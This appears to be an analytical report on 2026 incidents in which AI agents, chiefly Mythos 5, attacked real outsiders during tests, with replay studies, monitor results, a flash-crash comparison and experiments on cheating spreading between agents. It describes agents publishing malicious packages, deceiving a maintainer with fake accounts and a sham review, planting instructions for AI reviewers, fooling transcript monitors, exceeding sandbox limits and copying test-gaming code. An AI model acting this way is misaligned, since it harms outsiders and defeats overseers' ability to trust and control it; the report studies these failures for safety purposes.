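When the researchers inserted a line stating flatly that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by the original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. It stopped only when the text left no room for doubt, which is good evidence of recklessness, because a cautious agent would stop at a fair chance of hurting somebody.

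Reminders worked less well once the model had taken more turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two models it studied in depth. The effect may help explain why Lemkin's agent at Replit broke a code freeze after days of work. It also suggests that stating the limits once at the start, which worked in Yang and colleagues' short maintenance jobs, may work less well in a run of two thousand actions.

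Opus 4.7's behavior depended on a different belief, that it had permission. It already described the company as real, so more proof of that made no difference, but signs that it lacked permission changed what it did. It had assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company and the names matched. In the replays, its reasoning raised the question of ownership or permission only 1.5 percent of the time. When the researchers asked whether it had permission, 75 percent of its answers were yes. When they then asked who had granted permission, it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

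The results for the internal model undermine the encouraging part of Anthropic's July account. The researchers replayed the run from the moment at which the model had recognised a real company and stopped. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. If it had the same independent chance in every further stretch of ten actions, then after twelve stretches the chance that it had stopped would be

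1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49,

so it would have needed about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping. Anthropic points out that the chances may not be independent, in which case a model that does not stop early might go on indefinitely.

Yet the same model gave up every time when the researchers added instructions that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. GPT-5 cheated much less in Zhong and colleagues' experiment when it had a similar way out. The Opus 4.6 incident fits this pattern, because the way out that model had did not work. A working one might have prevented two of the four incidents.

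Resampling has weaknesses. Each replay starts after the model has done questionable things, which may make further harm more likely, and in the longer replays another Claude model simulates the outside world's responses. AI graders also classified most of the results. Anthropic therefore trusts the differences between conditions more than the absolute rates.

### Evidence from inside the models

Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it produces each word. One tool turns this activity into a paragraph of plain English, and another measures how closely it resembles the activity that normally precedes a given word.

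Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19 percent), the first tool produced a description along the lines of "this is real", although nothing in the nearby text expressed doubt. The second tool found traces of words such as "probably" at 11.6 percent of the positions where the model called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in comparable text. If the tools are right, the model sometimes represented doubt that it did not write down.

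These results are weak evidence that Mythos 5 knew. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and its 19 percent figure would mean little if it described genuine simulations as real almost as often. It also reported rationalisation in 4 percent of the model's answers to questions, but those answers were arguments for continuing, so the tool may have been describing the text. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own. The replays and the comparison with separate copies still support the case for biased reasoning, which doesn't depend on any claim about hidden knowledge.

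### A warning in the chain of thought

The model's reasoning contained an early sign of the attack. At action 82, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. It published the package some 1,300 actions later. If the actions were evenly spaced over a run of 10 to 34 hours, the sign appeared about 7 to 24 hours before publication, but nobody was monitoring the run as it happened.

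Automated review of the transcripts might not have helped. When Anthropic tested the kind of monitor it uses to review transcripts after the fact, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. The reasoning helped in the internal model's case, where the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. Anthropic's newer monitors, which it built after the incidents, block escape attempts as they happen and reliably caught the behaviour.

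### Repeating the behaviour in simulations

To measure how common the behaviour is, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. An AI auditor played the outside world and tried to bring out bad behaviour. A run counted as severely harmful if the model did something like planting a harmful package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Out of 150 runs, 82 percent were severely harmful for Mythos 5, 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. If each model had 150 runs, chance alone could move the two lower figures by seven or eight points, which is much more than the two-point gap between them.

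Anthropic presents the newer models as an improvement, and they are better than Mythos 5. But the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21 and 22 percent on the same test. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 12 percent. These figures suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually bad rather than that models are steadily improving.

Progress is clearer in a separate test, which gave models ordinary software jobs that they could not finish without crossing their sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try, but by its own figures the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried more often, in 70 percent of runs.

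These rates cannot be applied directly to real settings, because the auditor was looking for harmful behaviour and nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear limits. In every run of the capture-the-flag test where a model did severe harm, it had also said, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 called the whole environment simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. A model that attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation would do no damage outside one. The July incidents show that Mythos 5 could not reliably distinguish simulations from real systems, but the simulations cannot show whether the newer models can.

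Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its eight production models carried it out, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat did so in 38 percent of runs. This comparison isolates the effect of rewarding cheating better than OpenAI's evidence did, though it used a different company's model and a much easier attack.

### Why Mythos 5 was worse

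Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, but it found that its choice of which version to release probably contributed. It had trained two versions of the model, only one of which practised on exercises where something legitimately blocks the task and the only rewarded response is to accept failure. The version trained without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

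In a later experiment, researchers went back to a point midway through training and continued with a wider range of such exercises. The average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. This shows that the training can help, but not how much the smaller, earlier set of exercises would have achieved, so the incident might have happened with the other version too.

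Training may also have taught the models to assume that they are in simulations, because during training they usually are. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. The card was fake, so no harm was done, but the model had no reliable way to tell when the same reasoning would be wrong.

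### Whether a false belief excuses the act

A mistaken belief usually excuses harm if it is honest and reasonable. A demolition worker whose employer has said a building is empty, and who has seen nothing to suggest otherwise, is not reckless if somebody turns out to be inside, but would be reckless to go ahead after hearing voices through the wall and deciding they must be a recording.

Mythos 5 resembles the second worker. Its belief began with a false statement from its operator, which excuses the first few steps, but it kept the belief by explaining away nearly everything that contradicted it. The replays also suggest it would have gone ahead even with considerable doubt. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 2 percent or less and carried on. An agent that always goes ahead at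 a true risk of 5 percent will hit a real target about once in twenty times.

This excuse doesn't apply to Opus 4.7, because its output described the company as real. It was wrong about having permission, and a single question was enough to reveal the mistake. The internal model did test its assumption, though it interpreted the results with a bias. Opus 4.6's behaviour is the easiest to defend because it tried eight times to stop, but it never checked whether it had permission to enter the machines it found.

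*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the same model after it had targeted real people in a UK government test. The researchers advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because an AI system that behaves well only when it recognises that a situation is real is unsafe, even if it usually judges correctly.

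The models' faults do not excuse the companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the problem lies in the supply of tests rather than in four separate models, since one partner built all four exercises. In *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), Kok Tin Gan of the security firm NyxLab similarly says that nobody should be surprised when an AI with a goal and a free choice of methods goes beyond its intended scope. Anthropic now accepts much of this and asks testers to confirm that a task can be solved, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording still sets a clear limit if the internet turns out to be available.

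But the shared environment does not explain why models behaved so differently in it. Anthropic put other models in Mythos 5's position at the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the package. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 declined to take the next step every time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23 percent of the time. No model was safe in every situation, since Opus 5 almost always went ahead from the point where the internal model had begun attacking its neighbours. Better isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and using a different model would probably have prevented some of them.

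### METR's investigation

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. The company has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, on wider terms than OpenAI gave its outside investigators. METR has eight weeks, which it and Anthropic can extend. It is allowed to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to give it confidential information. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves and trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and that it expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

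METR's list of publications contained no report on the four incidents as of 23 November 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is separate and relied solely on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. For now, outsiders can check the most worrying case themselves, because Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript. In July, Anthropic said it could not yet release the other transcripts without exposing the organisations that the models had attacked.

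## The UK government test in which an agent tried to deceive a software maintainer

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, while Anthropic was contacting the organisations its models had broken into, copies of Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a UK government test. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the science and technology department, was measuring how well AI agents could hack. It ran seven models 122 times in total on two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data.

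According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking activity. The agents therefore did not have to break out of anything.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 during one long effort.

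### What the agent did to the maintainer

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that its target network got software from GitHub, searched the site for related projects, and chose one whose owner had no connection to the test. It planned a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the real target was likely to install.

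The agent opened a GitHub account through an anonymity network, which helped it get past the site's sign-up checks. It then submitted a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code, which it presented as a fix for a crash. The change contained malicious code. The agent also used invented names to email the project's two maintainers and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants.

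A member of the public grew suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment for examining malware, and warned everyone on the page not to accept it. The agent denied the accusation and used a second fake account to post a favourable review. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of its reasoning, in which it planned to delay the review "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated." When a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an "honest mistake", pretended to correct them and tried to put the malicious code back. The maintainer refused the change. The agent kept trying until it ran out of tokens, about 34 hours after it started.

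This was a near miss for the maintainer but technically an incident for the person who examined the code, because the agent briefly gained access to the isolated environment, although that environment existed to contain such code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

The MJ Rathbun agent had also attacked a maintainer who rejected its code, but openly, in a blog post under its own name. The Mythos 5 agent hid that it was both the author of the code and the supposedly independent reviewer. This kind of deception is more dangerous because open-source projects rely on strangers checking one another's work, and a busier maintainer might have accepted the second opinion.

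Anthropic examined the eight other Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. According to XenoSpectrum, the model repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password in six of them, and in five it tried to slip instructions to an AI system it expected to review its code. It also published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. Nobody has confirmed that any of this compromised a system.

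All of these were scope errors. The agents were still looking for the data they had been asked to find, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of that search.

### How AISI noticed

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through the anonymity network. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request. AISI declared a security incident and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI's staff had let a run continue after a similar alert a month earlier.

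AISI's quick response limited what else the agents could do, but the alert came after the malicious code had reached the maintainer, when the earliest unsanctioned actions were up to three days old. The alert also depended on the agent choosing a conspicuous tool. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, so an agent that opened its account over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

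Similar behaviour could also have gone unnoticed in earlier tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for such behaviour.

### How often it happened

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35:

9 ÷ 43 ≈ 21 percent, and 1 ÷ 35 ≈ 3 percent.

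Both figures are imprecise because there were so few runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about 11 to 35 percent for Mythos 5 and about 0.5 to 15 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between the models is probably real, because if they were equally prone to this behaviour, there would be only about a 2 percent chance that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for at most one of the ten runs that showed it.

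The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each if AISI divided them evenly. A model with the same 21 percent rate as Mythos 5 would have about a one in eight chance of taking none in nine runs, so the test is weak evidence about any one of the five.

The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and used. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had. Several runs also had the same faulty instructions. If the 43 runs were only as informative as half as many independent runs, the interval would widen to about 9 to 42 percent.

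All of these figures come from tests in which AISI had asked the agents to hack, removed the filters and set difficult tasks, some with instructions that ruled out the intended solution. An agent that books travel or fixes bugs rarely faces that combination, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

### The causes AISI identified

AISI attributes the behaviour to several factors. The task was hard and the agents were persistent. AISI had mistakenly made some runs harder by giving instructions that ruled out using the part of the network needed for the intended solution. The agents had open internet access, and their instructions did not forbid them to use it against outsiders or to deceive people. AISI also had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour during a run.

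AISI says that in some runs the agent attacked outsiders even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions cannot explain every attack. The faulty instructions did explicitly put part of the network off limits, but XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack that part in 7 of 10 runs with these instructions. This count is separate from the ten runs in which the agent acted against outsiders.

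That result makes the lack of a written rule a less convincing explanation. A model that breaks a rule in seven runs out of ten when the rule blocks its only route might also have broken a rule against contacting strangers. However, attacking part of a simulated network is much milder than deceiving a person, so the model might have followed the rule about strangers more often.

AISI blames itself for the open internet access. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It had also thought that models with alignment training might not need to be told to leave strangers alone. Although it had studied how models cheat on tests, it did not expect behaviour this severe.

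### Replaying the attack

AISI (2026) followed up in October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which introduced the replay study by Järviniemi and colleagues. They wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it mistook a real person for a character in the exercise. In its notes, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas".

When an agent's history grows too long for the model to process, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. Copies of the model then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator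 with no internet connection made up the results of their actions. The researchers separately asked other copies whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

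Anthropic's replays of the earlier incidents had produced much the same pattern. Here the prohibition cut the attack rate from 100 to 12 percent. That is a large effect for a short instruction, but an agent that ignores a plain prohibition about one time in eight needs a safeguard that works even if it doesn't cooperate.

The gap between answers and behaviour could have two causes. Mythos 5 might recognise the harm and proceed, or it might not consider the question until somebody asks. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) points out that the questions and the attacks came from separate trials, so it is possible that no single copy called the attack harmful and then carried it out. Across the models in the study, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that continued the attack included any explicit reasoning about harm, so in many of them the model probably never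 considered the question. In others, the model raised the possibility of harm and dismissed it. In one run, Mythos 5 noticed that a real user was active in a discussion it planned to tamper with, then decided the setting was "presumably staged".

Five other models, including Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often continued the attack under conditions in which they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear for Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 but was slight at most for the other three. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, though it also reasoned more often that it might be in a safety test. Models that stopped typically did not undo what the agent had already done to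 the maintainer.

These rates share a weakness with Anthropic's, because every trial started after the model had begun to misbehave.

### Bad arguments for a convenient conclusion

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the maintainer was not. They identified 15 kinds of argument in its answers that they considered invalid. In 90 percent of answers, Mythos 5 took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 34 percent, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the person it needed to attack must be part of the exercise. This is circular, because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 12 percent, it mentioned that the date was 2026, an argument it had also used before publishing its malicious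 package on PyPI.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, which is close to what Anthropic had called biased reasoning. One of their reasons is that every invalid argument they saw supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and so only the false view had to be defended with invalid arguments. The comparison between models is more persuasive. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable models from the same company, so the errors were not simply due to a lack of ability.

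It is still unclear whether the bad reasoning caused the attack or merely accompanied it. The clarifications made Mythos 5 give up its false belief when questioned, but it continued the attack, which suggests that the belief was not the reason it continued.

### A wider test

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which previous attempts had failed. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason models gave when they did not.

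| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

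The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it met or expected obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have succeeded. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because about three-quarters of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for its reasoning.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's models behaved worse with each generation. AISI had tested Astra before its public release. In 89 percent of runs, Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked because it recognized the simulation, and might behave better on the real internet, but the attacks were still outside the task it had been given.

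The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. A model that recognises such a test may behave well for that reason alone, and AISI says it cannot tell how much of the improvement is real.

In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in about a third of runs, whereas in AISI's test they tried to deliver malicious code in 1 percent of runs or fewer. The two tests counted different things, and Anthropic's could not be solved using only the permitted targets. Still, the difference is so large that neither rate can be treated as a fixed property of the model.

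### Anthropic's assessment

In its first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a "broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely.

By 23 October, Anthropic had shifted its emphasis to the model. It published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as AISI's study, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes the company as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty." Anthropic judged the case about as serious as the PyPI incident, but thought Mythos 5 had strayed somewhat less from its task this time because it had tried permitted methods first.

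Anthropic also replayed the run from the middle or later stages of the attack, and Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2 percent of continuations, Tech Times UK reports. In a separate test with added evidence that the developers were real, it stopped in 5 percent. According to XenoSpectrum, the model attacked less often if it recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once it had started. This resembles the momentum effect Anthropic had found in the earlier incidents, and suggests that monitoring is most useful before an agent commits to a plan.

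The two analyses support each other, but less strongly than independent ones would, because AISI and Anthropic discussed their findings while they worked. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped the newer models, while AISI thinks the models' awareness of being tested could account for the change. Both may be partly right, but AISI's caution is better founded for now, because a simulation that the models recognise cannot separate the two explanations. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

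### Whether the test design made the outcome unsurprising

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had given the agents unrestricted network access. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets, given that the classifiers were off too. AISI partly agrees, saying that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to advertise how powerful the developers' products were. That seems unlikely in this case, because a government institute detected and disclosed the behaviour, and Anthropic later criticised its own model for it.

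The objection is right about prevention. A network that only allowed agents to download approved tools would have stopped every attack on outsiders. The replays also suggest that a plain prohibition would have stopped many of them. AISI could have taken both precautions before July. It no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests.

Open access made the attacks possible, but it doesn't explain why the agents chose to attack, since all 122 runs had the same access and 112 of them involved no unsanctioned action. The missing classifiers don't explain the choice either, because the models still had the ordinary training that is supposed to make them unwilling to deceive people. If we should expect a model without filters to write to strangers under false names, then that training doesn't work as developers say it does.

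The conditions were also less unusual than AISI implies. Many agents in everyday use have open internet access because their tasks require it. AISI says the configurations it tested are not commercially available, but iTnews reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work without the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Claude Fable 5. Those organisations presumably set different tasks and monitor their networks more closely, but like AISI, they rely on the model to leave outsiders alone.

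## Failures that spread between systems: the 2010 flash crash and a 2026 experiment

In the UK test, one agent left accounts and instructions behind, and later agents found and used them. Failures can spread between systems in this way even when no single system is very capable. A well-documented example from before today's AI is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when simple trading programs reacting to one another drove US share prices down and up again within about half an hour, apparently without any trader intending it.

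### How the flash crash unfolded

The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash jointly. Their findings of 30 September 2010 appear in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes them at length.

Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt, and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to offset possible losses on shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

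High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first but soon began selling them. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. This trading raised the volume, and CNNMoney (2010) reports that the fund's program responded by placing more sell orders.

The volume rule made a large difference to the speed. Kirilenko and colleagues found that trading per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. The program finished its order in about 19 minutes. At the earlier volume, the same rule would have taken roughly

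19 minutes × 8 = 152 minutes,

or two and a half hours, which would have given buyers much longer to appear.

By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, and the buy orders waiting for it had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. They do this when the latest price is about to set off a chain of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

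Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels, and some securities traded for a penny. Some of these trades were made at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers post because they are required to quote a price, and that they don't expect anyone to accept. The exchanges later cancelled the trades. The Dow Jones index had dropped nearly 1,000 points at its worst, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value, but most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

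The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) report no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, and note that the same seller had made hedging trades of similar size before. The fund's program followed its operator's instructions. Of the errors described earlier, a misspecified goal is the closest match, because selling a fixed share of the volume only approximates selling without disturbing the market.

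### Disagreement over the causes

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. When a price was about to move, the traders' programs took the last contracts at the old price, ahead of slower traders. This hardly matters in a calm market, but it speeds up a fall. The regulators' account of the trigger drew partly on an early version of this analysis, so the two are not independent.

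*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) puts more weight on the links between markets. Normally, traders who buy in one market and sell in another keep prices in line. If they stop, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in a single market. The evidence for this is suggestive, not conclusive. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, one of the two researchers compares the breakdown to the mild first waves of an earthquake and argues that someone should watch for it. It would be a useful indicator, but it would give very little warning.

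The US government later blamed a trader, Navinder Sarao, for contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Economists who re-examined the trading data thought it highly unlikely that these orders had caused the crash. It is still unclear what failed first, but the crash can be explained without assuming that any of the programs was clever. A rule that was harmless in an ordinary market became dangerous when other programs' reactions fed back into it.

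### Vaid's experiments on cheating

AI agents can influence one another more directly, by reading one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads this way. Vaid preregistered the 17 experiments, fixing their design and predictions in advance. They involved 20,111 agents on six commercial models, counting an agent again for every round it worked. About four-fifths ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

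Each agent received one of Zhong and colleagues' programming problems, in which one test expects a wrong answer. Its instructions prohibited tailoring the code to the tests and allowed it to give up and explain why. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' submitted code. An automatic check accepted only code that passed the visible tests, so it rejected honest solutions and accepted code tailored to the tests.

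When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, the rate was 94 percent among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4 percent among those that had seen only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the influence of teammates, because a problem that is easy to cheat on would both put more cheats in the record and lead more agents to cheat. Vaid avoided this in other experiments by planting the cheats. One planted, accepted cheat raised the rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

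Luna's starting cheating rate of 44 percent was high because one sentence in the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among single agents that read that sentence and saw no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. A hint about how the code is checked can therefore be enough to produce a team's first cheat, even without a bad example.

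Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Not all Claude models are as resistant. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed agents programs written by a small model that had learned to cheat in training. The older Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in 52 to 85 percent of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw. GPT-5.5 did so less than 1 percent of the time, but when its first attempt failed and it could try again, it cheated in up to about 30 percent of cases.

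Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, or they may learn from it a method that works. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted, which is evidence for the first explanation. But most also copied a cheat marked as rejected, which suggests that the method mattered too.

### Rejections and warnings

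Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat gives little protection. In one experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats also cheated (34 percent). That rate is much lower than after an acceptance but still about five times the rate among agents working alone. Vaid's conclusion is fair for the audit but somewhat understates the protection the reviewer gave.

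Warnings worked better if they came early. When a cheat carried no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they had seen no warning, 12 of 80 if an honest teammate had posted one in the team chat, and 2 of 80 if there had been two warnings. Each warning named the faulty test and repeated the rule. Once the system had accepted the cheat, however, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. A note that an honest agent left in the record itself, instead of in the team chat, made almost no difference.

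Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of them cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over in a new session with only the first agent's notes, most of this difference disappeared (39 against 32 percent).

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how ideas, rather than cheats, spread between agents, and found weaker spread. They instructed one agent in a team of six to convert the others to a cause. Harmless causes such as whale conservation spread more easily than harmful ones such as AI supremacy, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. They call the risk "real but currently limited". Models may treat code written to satisfy a faulty test more like a harmless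 cause than a harmful one, which would help explain why Vaid's cheats spread so well.

### When a cheat grows and when it dies out

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by the average number of people each patient infects. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, apply the same idea to agents. In the simplest case,

new cheaters per cheater = agents who see the cheat × share who copy it.

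If the result is above one, each step produces more cheaters than the last, and if it is below one, the chain dies out. Suppose six agents see each cheat and copy it at the rates from Vaid's warning experiment.

| Warnings | Share who cheat | New cheaters per cheater | Result of one cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 6 × 0.76 ≈ 4.6 | About 440 new cheaters at the fourth step |
| One | 15% | 6 × 0.15 = 0.9 | About 10 cheaters in total |
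| Two | 2.5% | 6 × 0.025 = 0.15 | About 1.2 cheaters in total |

The total of 10 is the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9). One warning is only just enough to keep the cheating from growing. If eight agents saw each cheat instead of six, each cheat would lead to an average of 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 more, and the cheating would grow despite the warning. A company could cause this by enlarging its teams, without any change in the agents.

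Wu and colleagues caution that nobody can read this number directly from a test of a single step, and Vaid's larger experiment shows why. It placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours over several rounds. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds, or by a factor of about 1.4 a round:

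(30 ÷ 11)^(1/3) ≈ 1.4.

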